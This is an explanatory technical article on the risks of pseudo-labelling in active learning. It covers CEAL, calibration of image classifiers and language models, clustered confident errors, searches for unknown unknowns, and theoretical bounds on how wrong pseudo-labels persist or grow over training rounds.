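# Confidently Wrong Pseudo-Labels: The Risks of Self-Labelling in Active Learning

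## How a model comes to label its own training data

Active learning is a method of training a machine-learning model in rounds, in which people label only the examples that a selection rule picks. A label is the answer attached to an example, such as the name of the animal in a photograph or the topic of a news story. Many models learn by adjusting their predictions to match such labels, which often take a lot of time to produce. In speech recognition, unlabelled recordings are plentiful, but Settles (2009) reports in *Active Learning Literature Survey* that one minute of audio can take ten minutes to transcribe word by word and nearly seven hours to mark up sound by sound.

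The process starts from a small labelled set and a large pool of unlabelled examples. The most common way to choose which examples people label next is uncertainty sampling. The model predicts an answer for every example in the pool, and people label the examples with the lowest confidence, meaning the probability the model gives its own answer. Settles compared this with random selection on 400 points from two clusters on a plane. A simple classifier reached 70% accuracy when trained on 30 randomly chosen points and 90% when trained on 30 chosen by uncertainty sampling. On the real task of telling baseball posts from hockey posts in an archive of online discussions, accuracy after 30 queries was 73% with random selection and 81% with uncertainty sampling.

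Uncertainty sampling uses only a few examples per round and leaves the rest of the pool unused. Self-labelling adds some of these unused examples to training. The model labels the ones on which its confidence is high, and training then treats those labels, called pseudo-labels, as if they were true.

The idea of training a model on its own labels goes back to the 1960s. Scudder (1965), in *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines*, analysed a machine for detecting an unknown pattern in noise. The machine converged to the best possible detector when it had a teacher but not when it learned from its own output, though Scudder calculated that it would perform almost as well in any practical case. Fralick (1967) took up the same problem in *Learning to recognize patterns without a teacher*. In 1995 Yarowsky applied repeated self-labelling to words with several senses.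 The program worked on unannotated English text and relied on the fact that a word tends to keep one sense within a document and one sense next to a given neighbour. Its accuracy exceeded 96%. *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (Kage, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2024) identifies Lee's *Pseudo-Label* (2013) as the first use of the method with deep networks on images.

### The combined loop

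Settles describes self-labelling and uncertainty sampling as attacks on one problem from opposite directions, and lists systems that joined active learning with learning from unlabelled data from 1998 onward. A typical combination runs like this:

1. People label a small starting set, and the model trains on it.
2. The model predicts an answer, with a confidence, for every example in the pool.
3. The examples with the lowest confidence go to people, whose labels join the training set for good.
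4. Every prediction with a confidence above some threshold, say 99%, becomes a pseudo-label.
5. The model trains again, on human labels and pseudo-labels together.
6. The loop returns to step 2 and continues until the money for human labels runs out.

Examples that are neither uncertain enough for step 3 nor confident enough for step 4 wait in the pool.

The threshold matters because a classifier retrained on all of its own predictions performs just as it did before, as Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022) point out in *Self-Training*. Selecting the confident predictions helps only if the classifier makes most of its mistakes near the boundary between classes, where its confidence is low. A low threshold lets in more wrong labels, while a very high one relies heavily on confidence scores that may be biased because they come from a small labelled sample. Instead of using a fixed threshold,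 some methods accept a set share of the most confident predictions and raise that share each round. Others compute an upper bound on the error rate among accepted predictions and choose the threshold that minimises that bound.

### Cost-Effective Active Learning

The best-known early form of the loop for deep networks is Cost-Effective Active Learning, or CEAL. *Cost-Effective Active Learning for Deep Image Classification* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) introduced it and tested it on photographs of celebrities and on Caltech-256, a set of images of objects in 256 categories. People first labelled 10% of the training images in each class. In each later round they labelled the images the model was most uncertain about, 2,000 for the faces and 1,000 for the objects.

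For pseudo-labels CEAL looks at the entropy of the network's output instead of the top probability alone:

H(x) = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ

Here pⱼ is the probability the network gives to class j for image x. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads over more classes. When H(x) is below a cut-off δ, the network's top class becomes the pseudo-label. Wang and colleagues set δ to 0.05 for the faces and 0.005 for the objects. With natural logarithms, the first value requires a top probability above 99% and the second above 99.9%.

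They derive the procedure from a single objective, which training minimises over the network's weights W and the unknown labels yᵢ together:

−(1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ; W)

CEAL alternates between training the weights with the labels fixed and choosing pseudo-labels with the weights fixed. In the second step, the label that minimises an image's term in the objective is the network's own prediction, the class to which it already gives the highest probability. The objective therefore falls as the network becomes more confident in a pseudo-label, whether or not that label is correct, and only the human labels tie the objective to the correct classes.

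The cut-off becomes stricter over the rounds. Wang and colleagues set a ceiling, δ, on a prediction's uncertainty and subtract a decay term from it after each retraining. This is meant to keep the labels reliable as the improving network becomes confident about more images. In their introduction, however, they describe a confidence threshold that starts high and decreases as the network improves, which sounds like a loosening. If each update subtracts one step of the published decay rate, δ reaches zero after about fifteen updates, and from then on no prediction qualifies.

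CEAL also erases its pseudo-labels after each retraining and returns the images to the pool, where the new network scores them again. A wrong label therefore persists only if the new network repeats it. This safeguard is only partial, because the new network has just trained on the wrong label. In the generic algorithm that Amini and colleagues set out, by contrast, an example leaves the pool once it has a pseudo-label, and the label stays in the training set until the end, even if it is wrong.

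CEAL also gives each pseudo-label the same weight as a human label in its training loss. Other designs limit the influence of pseudo-labels. The algorithm of Amini and colleagues includes a coefficient that sets their total weight. In *Not All Labels Are Equal*, Elezi, Yu and colleagues (2021) trained a network to find objects in photographs and made sure that half the images in every training batch had human labels.

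### What a pseudo-label contains

CEAL's pseudo-labels are hard, meaning that each names a single class. A soft pseudo-label keeps the model's probability for every class. In an example from Kage and colleagues, a model gives three classes the probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The soft label is that list of probabilities, and the hard label is 0, 1, 0.

Under the usual loss function, cross-entropy, training pushes each class's score by the label minus the prediction. The hard label pushes the three scores by −0.1, +0.4 and −0.3, so the model becomes more confident in its second class. The soft label pushes every score by zero if the same model trains on the same input. Soft labels therefore change the model only when labelling and training differ, for instance when one network labels and another learns, or when the model trains on a distorted copy of the image. Kage and colleagues find that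 most methods use hard labels because these labels drive the model towards confident answers.

A soft label is the more cautious choice when the model is unsure. If the model gives its top class 60%, the soft label keeps the 40% assigned to the other classes. It helps little with a confident error, because if the model gives the wrong class 99%, the soft label does too.

Language models need a different way to obtain a label, because they write out answers instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes. The system randomly samples many answers to the same question and takes the most frequent final answer as the pseudo-label. The share of samples that agree with it is the confidence. If 24 of 32 sampled solutions to an arithmetic problem reach the answer 18, the pseudo-label is 18, with a confidence of 75%. If that clears the threshold, the model trains on those 24 solutions. Voting removes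 errors that vary from sample to sample, but if most samples misread the question in the same way, their wrong answer becomes the pseudo-label.

### How 4% becomes a majority

Because pseudo-labels take little effort to produce, there are usually far more of them than human labels, and a small error rate can produce many errors. Suppose people label 200 examples and the model then labels 6,000 more, 4% of them wrongly. The training set now contains 240 wrong labels. With these quantities, the wrong labels outnumber the human labels whenever the model's error rate is above about 3.3%. An error rate of 4% is realistic. At a confidence threshold of 99%, Elezi and colleagues found that between 3.3% and 4.4% of pseudo-labels were wrong, depending on the round.

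The training set in this example is still 96% correct overall, but how much harm the errors do depends on how they are distributed. Suppose there are ten classes of equal size, each with 20 human labels and 600 pseudo-labelled images. If the errors are independent from one image to the next, each class has about 24 wrong labels among 620, and the correct labels far outnumber them. If the errors are shared, and all 240 come from the model mistaking potted plants for vases, 39% of the plant images are labelled as vases. Only 20 plant images have human labels to counter those 240 consistent errors.

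CEAL's own experiments started with far more human labels. On the face data, people had labelled roughly 4,500 of the 44,708 training images before the first pseudo-label appeared. Wang and colleagues report pseudo-label error under 3% on that data, and they pseudo-labelled between 10% and 60% of images, depending on the settings. Even with 60% of images pseudo-labelled and a 3% error rate, the network would have added about 800 wrong labels, fewer than one for every five human labels. These good results transfer poorly to a project with 200 human labels.

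A count of labels also doesn't show how their influence changes over time. With cross-entropy loss, if training continues from the same weights, a pseudo-label accepted at 99% confidence produces a gradient of magnitude only 0.01 on its class's score, so a wrong one changes little at first. But if later human labels lower the model's confidence in that answer to 60%, the gradient towards the wrong answer grows to 0.4. If the loop keeps its pseudo-labels, a wrong one therefore mainly makes the error harder to correct. If the network instead trains from scratch each round, all the labels act at full strength from the start.

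### Why people do not see the confident errors

People go on labelling in every round, but the selection rule steers them away from such mistakes. In steps 3 and 4 of the loop, people label the examples with the lowest confidence, while those with the highest confidence go into the training set with the model's predictions as labels. As long as the pool contains enough examples below the threshold to fill each batch of queries, people never see a wrong prediction above it.

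Ordinary active learning can also miss a model's confident errors. Settles describes uncertainty sampling as concentrating on the boundary between classes and assuming that the model already predicts the rest of the pool correctly. Where that assumption fails, the model mislabels some examples but does not train on those labels, whereas self-labelling adds them to the training data.

Elezi and colleagues illustrate the problem with a photograph of a potted plant, one of the classes their network recognised worst. The network misclassified the plant with high confidence, so uncertainty sampling did not select the image for human labelling, and pseudo-labelling gave it the wrong label. To fix this, they compared the network's predictions for each image and its mirror image, and ranked images for human labelling by the disagreement between the two multiplied by the entropy. On the three worst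 classes, choosing images by entropy alone was barely better than choosing at random, while choosing by disagreement raised accuracy by up to 24%.

The mirror test can still catch an error only when the model's predictions differ between the two versions. If the model makes the same confident error on both, disagreement and entropy are both low. Query-by-committee, an older selection rule that trains several models and sends people the examples on which their predictions differ, similarly misses mistakes that all the models make.

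CEAL returns pseudo-labelled images to the pool, so a person may catch an error if a later network is less sure of the image. The published experiments also continued until people had labelled every training image, but a project that uses the method to save labour stops long before that. By then it may have thousands of human labels, nearly all on uncertain examples, and these can't be used to estimate how many pseudo-labels are wrong. That requires checking examples chosen without regard to confidence, or comparing the pseudo-labels with trusted labels.

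## Measurements of how often confident predictions are wrong

Self-labelling assumes that high-confidence predictions are very likely to be right. Researchers can test this by running a fixed model on labelled examples it did not train on, then recording each prediction's confidence and whether it was correct. This gives the share of labels accepted at a given confidence threshold that would be wrong. It doesn't measure how those wrong labels would affect the model, because the model never trains on them.

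### Calibration error

A model is perfectly calibrated if, among all its predictions with confidence p, a share p is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write this as

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p

where Ŷ is the predicted class, Y the true class and P̂ the confidence. Of 100 predictions with 80% confidence, 80 should be right.

Suppose 1,000 predictions exceed a confidence threshold of 0.95, with an average confidence of 0.98. A calibrated model would get about 20 of them wrong. If the model gets 90 wrong instead, its accuracy on these predictions is 0.91, and the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.07.

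Few predictions share exactly the same confidence, so researchers sort them into bins, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and measure the gap in each. Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here |Bₘ| is the number of predictions in bin m, n is the total number, and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and average confidence.

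ECE can be a misleading measure of how safe self-labelling is. If the 1,000 predictions above come from a test set of 10,000, and the other 9,000 are perfectly calibrated, ECE is only 0.007, which looks excellent even though 9% of the pseudo-labels would be wrong. ECE also increases when a model is underconfident, although such a model makes fewer errors above a threshold than its confidence implies.

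### Image classifiers

Guo and colleagues found that the deep networks of 2017 were overconfident. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a 110-layer network had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for a five-layer network designed in 1998. Most of the networks they tested on images and text had an ECE between 4% and 10%.

They explain that a network can still lower its loss by becoming more confident after it classifies nearly all its training examples correctly. In one training run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the network's probabilities got worse. Projects with a few hundred human labels may be especially prone to this overconfidence, since a large network soon fits so few examples perfectly.

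Guo and colleagues also proposed a simple correction called temperature scaling, which divides the network's class scores by a number T before converting them to probabilities. A T above 1 lowers every confidence. For the 110-layer network, temperature scaling cut ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. It doesn't change the top class, so every wrong prediction remains wrong. With two classes, it is equivalent to moving the threshold. If T is 2, a 95% threshold after scaling accepts the same predictions as a 99.7% threshold before scaling.

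The correction also needs labelled examples that resemble the data the model will make predictions on. In active learning, people mostly label examples the model found uncertain, so the labelled examples don't meet this condition.

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that the most recent image models were among the best calibrated. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that three later families of models were underconfident on ImageNet, a standard collection of web photographs. One of them, ConvNeXt, had an accuracy of 86.2% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, while the older Vision Transformer had an accuracy of 81.8% and an ECE of 0.038. ConvNeXt's higher ECE is no reason to trust its confident labels less, because the error reflects underconfidence.

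These encouraging results may not extend far beyond web photographs. On four sets of medical images, Hekler and colleagues found that calibration depended on the type of network, not on how recent it was. When they tested models on corrupted or unusual images, the older networks went from overconfident to extremely overconfident. Recalibration could also make calibration worse. On the most heavily corrupted images, temperature scaling raised the ECE of one newer model by 0.034.

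### Language models

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026) reports a preregistered study in which language models were overconfident on average. They were more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones.

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimated how likely it was to resolve each of 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its average estimate was 62%, but it resolved about 10%. It tended to give higher estimates to the conjectures it went on to resolve, so its confidence still helped to rank the problems.

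Confidence scores can even fail to rank correct predictions above wrong ones. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on judging the age of a text's author. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to correctness or negatively related to it. Newer or more accurate models are not necessarily better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 questions, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

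In self-labelling, the model also judges its own answers, which can inflate its confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares models' confidence in the same answer when it is presented as their own or as a user's. Confidence was up to 26% higher when the answer was presented as the model's own. Presenting the model's answer as the user's reduced the overconfidence without retraining.

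In several of these studies, the confidence score was a number the model wrote out. Self-labelling systems often use the share of sampled answers that agree instead, so the amount of overconfidence may differ.

### Error rates above a threshold

The most relevant figure is the share of wrong answers among those that clear a confidence threshold, and some studies report it directly. *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (2026) tested one model on several sets of science and security questions. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) tested two models, Jev and Laya, on sorting short questions and requests by type.

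| Study | Model and test | Threshold | Predictions above it | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Auditing System-1 Models* | Biology questions | 0.9 | 848 | 3.9% |
| | Cybersecurity questions | 0.9 | 550 | 7.5% |
| | Questions on scientific papers | 0.9 | 21 | 38.1% |
| *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* | Jev, TREC | 0.8 | 169 | 7.7% |
| | Jev, CLINC150 | 0.8 | 849 | 3.3% |
| | Jev, MASSIVE | 0.8 | 735 | 5.9% |
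| | Laya, TREC | 0.8 | 127 | 51.2% |
| | Laya, CLINC150 | 0.8 | 145 | 26.9% |
| | Laya, MASSIVE | 0.8 | 89 | 30.3% |

A calibrated model would have at most 10% of its predictions wrong above a threshold of 0.9 and at most 20% above 0.8. Jev does much better than that and Laya much worse. The figure for scientific papers rests on only 21 answers, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 59%. Still, error rates above the same threshold clearly differ a lot between models and datasets. The object detector of Elezi and colleagues used a threshold of 99%, at which calibration would allow at most 1% of pseudo-labels to be wrong, but more than 3% were.

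### Where confident errors gather

Confident errors tend to fall into groups, and one common cause is classes that look alike. Laya labelled requests for a definition as requests for a description 49 times in the TREC test. *Analyzing Large Language Models on Japanese Focus Particle Inference* (2026) found that two kinds of sentence pair accounted for over 60% of the mistakes made with more than 95% confidence on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. In one kind, the sentences look similar but the second does not follow from the first.

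Rare classes cause trouble because the model has few examples to learn from, and standard benchmarks tend to hide this. *Identifying Wrongly Predicted Samples* (Aljundi, Chumerin and Olmeda Reino, 2021) points out that researchers mostly test active learning on pools artificially balanced to have the same number of examples per class.

Confidence can also stay high when the inputs become harder or less familiar. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports that the accuracy of three chatbots fell on cases under modern statutes while their average stated confidence stayed between 8.8 and 9.4 out of 10. Across the whole test, ChatGPT gave a wrong answer with a confidence of at least 9 in 6.7% of cases, Perplexity in 15.0% and Meta AI in 31.7%.

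Another cause of confident errors is a misleading feature in the training data. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, describe a classifier trained only on black dogs and on white and brown cats. Colour separates the two classes perfectly, so the classifier can learn to rely on it and then label every white dog in the pool as a cat with high confidence.

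Errors can also be concentrated in part of a single class. Thapaliya, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Where LLM Annotators Fail*, had a language model label the nodes of five networks, such as research papers linked by citations. They sorted the nodes into clusters with similar content and measured label accuracy in each. On papers from the computer-science database DBLP, the model labelled 64.7% of the "Database" class correctly. Accuracy within that class ranged from 21.6% in the worst cluster to 81.0% in the best.

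If clusters didn't matter, the ratio of the variation between clusters to the variation expected from sampling noise alone would be near 1. It was between 14.8 and 125.3 on the five real networks, and 1.1 on an artificial network in which errors depended only on class. The average gap between a class's best and worst cluster was 14 percentage points on PubMed, a network of medical papers, and at least 55 on the other four real networks.

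These figures describe the accuracy of all the labels, not just the confident ones. They matter for self-labelling because an average error rate, even for a single class, can be low while most labels in one region are wrong. Thapaliya and colleagues estimate each region's reliability without true labels by checking whether the model gave neighbouring nodes the same label. They acknowledge that this overestimates reliability where neighbours share the same mistake.

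### Searching for unknown unknowns

Researchers call confident errors "unknown unknowns" because the model's confidence gives users no sign that anything is wrong. Random checks can be a very slow way to find them. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) gives the example of a classifier that looks for hate speech, which makes up less than 0.1% of web pages. If the classifier is right 95% of the time on each class, people would have to inspect about 20,000 pages to find one page of hate speech that it had labelled harmless.

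Attenberg and colleagues paid people to find web pages that the classifier would get wrong. The payment for each error rose with the classifier's confidence, up to 50 cents. In an early version, people mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged as hate speech, since these were easier to find than hate speech it had missed. The researchers then made finding missed hate speech a separate task.

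People who deliberately searched for the classifier's errors found them at a higher rate than a standard check, in which people inspected equal numbers of pages from each band of confidence. For hate speech, 27% of the pages the searchers submitted were errors, against 9% in the standard check. For adult content, the figures were over 25% and 16%. The searchers' rates don't measure how common errors are in a pool, because the searchers were looking for errors. In a quarter of the errors they found, the classifier had passed the page as harmless with 100% confidence. The errors also formed coherent groups.

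Lakkaraju and colleagues used this grouping to automate the search. Their method takes the examples that a model assigns to a chosen class with confidence above 65% and groups them by similar features and confidence. A person labels one example from each group. The method then repeatedly picks the group where errors have been most frequent so far, with a bonus for groups it has sampled little, and a person labels another example from it.

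They tested the search on a cat-and-dog classifier that had trained only on black dogs and on cats that were not black. The search concentrated on groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs that the classifier had labelled as cats. It made few queries about white cats, which the classifier usually got right. With the same number of human labels, the search outperformed both random checks and checks of the least confident predictions. It works only if the available features can tell the groups apart. Otherwise, it does no better than random checking.

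### What a higher threshold achieves

Raising the confidence threshold usually lowers the error rate. *CropCop* (2026) describes a classifier that recognises 120 plant conditions. A compressed version made 82 wrong predictions with confidence above 0.95, 18 above 0.99 and none above 0.999. The test images came from the same collection as the training images, so the results may not hold in the field.

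Bossér, Sörstadius and Haghir Chehreghani (2020) found similar evidence in active learning. In *Model-Centric and Data-Centric Aspects of Active Learning for Neural Network Models*, they started with 1,000 human labels on a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. A threshold of 0.8 nearly halved the share of wrong pseudo-labels compared with no threshold. They retrained the network after each batch of pseudo-labels, so earlier pseudo-labels may have caused some of the errors.

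How much a threshold helps depends on the data. In the biosecurity tests, setting aside the least confident 40% of answers cut the error rate from 14.8% to 2.9% for biology, but only from 36.6% to 21.1% for cybersecurity. In one active-learning experiment on deliberately ambiguous digits, over 40% of the pseudo-labels that cleared the threshold were wrong. A threshold therefore needs to be checked on the pool it will be applied to, and some methods use a labelled random sample to choose one with a statistical guarantee.

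Low confidence also identifies only some of the errors. *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (2026) examined a model that classifies text as positive or negative about a particular person or organisation. On one collection, the error rate was 13.2% overall and 42.2% among the least confident tenth of predictions. That tenth is a good place to use human labels, but it contains only about a third of all the errors. About one in ten of the remaining predictions is wrong.

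A higher threshold removes the errors with the lowest confidence first. If the remaining errors have a common cause, they can become a larger part of the training data. Suppose 60 of the 90 wrong labels in the earlier example are scattered and 30 are white dogs labelled as cats with more than 99% confidence. Raising the threshold from 0.95 to 0.99 might cut the accepted predictions from 1,000 to 600 and the scattered errors from 60 to 6. The overall error rate would fall from 9% to 6%, but the mislabelled dogs would rise from 3% of the pseudo-labels to 5%.

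## What theory says about wrong pseudo-labels over repeated rounds

Theory can show whether a model trained on wrong pseudo-labels will drop those errors, repeat them or add to them. The answer depends heavily on the assumptions about the data and where the errors occur.

### One wrong label

Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into cats and dogs, and it gives one white dog a probability of 0.96 of being a cat. The threshold is 0.95, so "cat" becomes the pseudo-label. With two classes, the probability of "cat" depends on a single score z:

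p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A probability of 0.96 corresponds to z = ln(0.96/0.04) = 3.18. The cross-entropy loss for the label "cat" is −ln p, and its gradient with respect to the score is

∂(−ln p)/∂z = −(1 − p) = −0.04

Training moves the score z against the gradient, so z rises. With a step size of 1, one step raises z from 3.18 to 3.22 and the confidence from 0.960 to 0.9615. The calculation doesn't use the true class. The gradient shrinks as the confidence grows but never changes sign, so the confidence in "cat" keeps rising and reaches about 0.992 after 100 such steps.

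A human label of "dog" on the same photograph would push the score the other way with a gradient of 0.96, 24 times as strong. One correct label therefore balances 24 wrong ones at this confidence. More generally, if a model can't tell a group of photographs apart, training settles at a confidence in "cat" equal to the share of their labels that are "cat".

The error also spreads to similar examples. In a linear model the score is a weighted sum of an example's features, so a training step on one photograph changes the scores of all photographs with similar features. Suppose the model gives a second photograph of a white dog a confidence of 0.94 for "cat", just below the threshold of 0.95. Suppose also that both feature vectors have length 1 and their dot product, a measure of similarity, is 0.9. Each step on the first photograph then raises the second one's score by 0.9 times as much as the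 first one's. After six steps the second photograph is above the threshold, and in the next round it gets a wrong pseudo-label too.

Confidence can rise even when the model's answers don't change. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, show that a linear model can fit its own hard labels as well as possible by multiplying all its weights by a large number, which moves every confidence towards 1 without changing any prediction. Only regularisation, which in their analysis is a limit on the size of the weights, prevents this.

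Multiplying the weights works like temperature scaling in reverse. If the weights and scores double, a threshold of 0.95 accepts predictions that had a confidence of only 0.82 a round earlier, although the model has learned nothing. A rule that accepts the most confident 20% of predictions avoids this problem, because doubling the scores doesn't change their ranking. *Confidence Regularized Self-Training* instead regularises confidence during training, so that the model is less likely to become overconfident in a wrong class.

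### The price of random errors

A training set contains many labels, and correct ones can cancel wrong ones. The classical result on this comes from Angluin and Laird (1988), who in *Learning from Noisy Examples* studied two-class labels that a random process flips with probability η, independently for each example. From their bound on the number of examples a learner needs, it follows that n such labels are worth about

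n(1 − 2η)²

clean ones. To see why, count a correct label as +1 and a wrong one as −1. The sum of n labels then points towards the truth by n(1 − 2η) on average, while its random fluctuations are of order √n. The ratio of the two is √n(1 − 2η), the same as for n(1 − 2η)² clean labels. When η is 0.5 the labels are coin flips and have no value.

Zhou and Li (2005) used this rule to control self-labelling in *Tri-Training*. Their method trains three classifiers, and when two agree on an unlabelled example, their answer becomes a pseudo-label for the third. The third classifier accepts a batch of new labels only if the larger, noisier training set should, by the rule, produce a more accurate classifier than the old one.

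Suppose we add 800 pseudo-labels, of which a share e is wrong, to 200 correct human labels. The combined set has a noise rate of 0.8e, so it is worth 1,000(1 − 1.6e)² correct labels. This exceeds 200 if 1 − 1.6e is greater than √0.2, or about 0.447, so e must be below about 35%.

| Share of the 800 that is wrong | Worth in clean labels, all labels weighted equally | Worth with the best weighting |
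|---|---|---|
| 4% | 876 | 877 |
| 10% | 706 | 712 |
| 20% | 462 | 488 |
| 30% | 270 | 328 |
| 35% | 194 | 272 |
| 40% | 130 | 232 |
| 50% | 40 | 200 |

The last column assumes that training weights each pseudo-label by 1 − 2e relative to a human label. The set is then worth 200 + 800(1 − 2e)² human labels, which is never less than the 200 human labels alone. So in this setting random errors do net harm only because training gives the pseudo-labels too much weight. The coefficient in Amini and colleagues' algorithm could correct for this, but setting it requires an estimate of e.

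By this arithmetic, the 4% error rate that Elezi and colleagues measured reduces the value of the data by only about an eighth. However, the rule comes from an upper bound on the number of examples a learner could need, so it compares guarantees, and two training sets that it rates as equal can still produce models of different accuracy.

### Why shared errors break the rule

The rule requires every example to have the same chance of being labelled wrongly. But a model's own errors depend on the example, because the same model gives a photograph the same wrong answer each time.

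If label errors are independent and random, with a rate below 50%, the true classifier disagrees with fewer labels on average than any other classifier. A learner that minimises disagreement therefore gets closer to the truth as examples accumulate. With pseudo-labels, the true classifier disagrees with every wrong label, while the model that produced the labels disagrees with none. Minimising disagreement then leads back to that model, however many pseudo-labels there are. The theory of majority votes also assumes independent errors.

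Suppose the 800 pseudo-labels include 30 white dogs, all labelled as cats, and no other errors. The 200 human labels include one white dog, labelled correctly. The error rate among the pseudo-labels is 3.75%, and the rule counts all 1,000 labels as equivalent to 884 clean ones. Among white dogs, though, 30 of 31 labels are wrong, so η is 0.97 and 1 − 2η is −0.94. Squaring removes the minus sign, so the rule counts these 31 labels as equivalent to 27 clean ones, even though they train the model to call white dogs cats.

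If the model recognises white dogs as a group but can't tell them apart, its confidence in "cat" settles at 30/31, or 97%. That is above the threshold, so the next round produces the same wrong labels. With a second correct human label, its confidence would settle at 30/32, or 94%, and the white dogs would no longer be pseudo-labelled. But uncertainty sampling is unlikely to request that label while the model is 97% confident.

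### When correct neighbours outvote a wrong label

In practice, a model trained on another model's pseudo-labels is often more accurate than the model that produced them. This requires something that stops the new model (the student) from simply copying the old one (the teacher). *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020) analyses one such constraint, input consistency, which penalises the student for giving different answers to an example and to slightly altered versions of it.

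They call two examples neighbours if some altered version of one coincides with an altered version of the other, where an alteration may be a crop, for instance, plus a small change to the pixels. For a set V of examples, N(V) is the set of all neighbours of its members. Their result needs three assumptions:

1. *Expansion.* Any small set of examples from a class has a much larger neighbourhood. For every set V that makes up at most a share a of class i, Pᵢ(N(V)) ≥ min{c·Pᵢ(V), 1}, where Pᵢ is the share of class i that a set contains and c is the expansion factor.
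2. *Separation.* Altering an example almost never changes its true class. The share of examples for which it can is at most μ.
3. *A reasonably good teacher.* The teacher mislabels less than a third of every class, and sets up to that size expand by a factor of more than 3.

Write ā for the teacher's error rate on its worst class, and let c be the smaller of 1/ā and the expansion factor. If the student minimises a weighted sum of its disagreement with the pseudo-labels and its inconsistency, then

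Err(student) ≤ 2/(c − 1) · Err(teacher) + 2c/(c − 1) · μ

Suppose the teacher is wrong on 10% of examples overall and on at most 16% of any class, and the expansion factor is 6. (Wei and colleagues show that certain simple clusters of data expand by 6 for sets of up to 16% of a class.) Then c is 6 and the bound is 4% plus 2.4μ. If c is close to 3, the bound is no lower than the teacher's error.

The proof is a counting argument. Suppose a perfectly consistent student repeats the teacher's mistakes on a set V that makes up 3% of the data. By expansion, the neighbourhood of V covers at least 18% of the data. The teacher mislabelled only 10%, so at least 8% of the data are neighbours of V with correct pseudo-labels. Consistency forces the student to give these neighbours the same wrong answers as V, so it matches wrong pseudo-labels on 3% of the data but contradicts correct ones on at least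 8%. Switching to the right answers would contradict only the 3%, so a student that minimises disagreement with the pseudo-labels will switch.

This argument fails once V is smaller than Err(teacher)/(c − 1), here 2% of the data, because the neighbours of such a small set could all lie among the teacher's other mistakes. Errors can also remain on another 2% of the data, among examples that the teacher labelled correctly, which gives the 4% in the bound.

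The bound covers even the least favourable data that satisfy the assumptions, so the student's actual error could be far below 4%. The theorem doesn't cover data with an expansion factor of 2, so a student trained on such data won't necessarily do worse than its teacher.

Shared errors can violate the assumptions in two ways. First, wrong labels may exceed the limit of one third of a class. In the earlier example of potted plants labelled as vases, 39% of the plant images had the wrong label. The language model that Thapaliya and colleagues tested mislabelled 35.3% of papers in the "Database" class, just above the limit. Second, the mistakes may form an isolated group. If the alterations are crops and mirror images, an altered white dog is still a white dog, and its neighbours may all be white dogs with the same wrong label. Alterations that change colours could connect white dogs to black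 ones, provided that they don't also connect dogs to cats. Wei and colleagues note that stronger alterations enlarge neighbourhoods and so improve the bound.

Expansion is hard to check in real data because it is a property of the whole population of possible images, and any two photographs in a training set are usually too different to be neighbours. Wei and colleagues therefore used a network that generates images. For images that a classifier got wrong, they found correctly classified neighbours among those the network could generate. The nearest images in a training set of 100,000 were much further away.

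The theorem also covers only one round, and its conclusion doesn't guarantee that its assumption holds for the next. The conclusion bounds the student's average error, but the assumption concerns the worst class. With ten classes of equal size, the average error can be 4% even if the error in one class is 40%.

### When the data change between rounds

Research on gradual domain adaptation directly studies self-labelling over many rounds. People label source data from one period or setting, and the data then shift step by step towards a target. At each step, the current model labels a new batch and a new model trains on those labels. Self-labelling on a fixed pool is a different setting, but it also moves from familiar to less familiar examples as the model becomes confident about more of the pool.

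Kumar and colleagues bound the loss of this procedure for linear models with two classes. They use the ramp loss, which is 1 for a misclassified example, falls as a correctly classified one gets further from the boundary, and is 0 beyond a fixed margin. Let R be the limit on the size of the weights and ρ the furthest that any example moves in one step. If the loss before a step is α and unlabelled data are unlimited, the loss after it is at most

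2α/(1 − ρR) + α*

where α* is the loss of the best linear classifier on the new data. The denominator accounts for the shift. A score can change by at most ρR in one step, so a newly misclassified example must have been near the boundary and already had a loss of at least 1 − ρR. The share of wrong pseudo-labels is therefore at most α/(1 − ρR).

The factor of 2 arises because each wrong pseudo-label can lead to two student errors. The student may copy the wrong label, and it may also reject a correct one while still fitting the whole set as well as the true classifier would.

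Over T steps these factors multiply, and the bound becomes β^(T+1)·α₀, where α₀ is the loss on the source and β = 2/(1 − ρR). Even if the shift at each step is tiny, β is at least 2, so a source loss of 1% gives a bound of at least 64% after five steps and 128% after six. The bound after six steps is uninformative because the loss can't exceed 100%.

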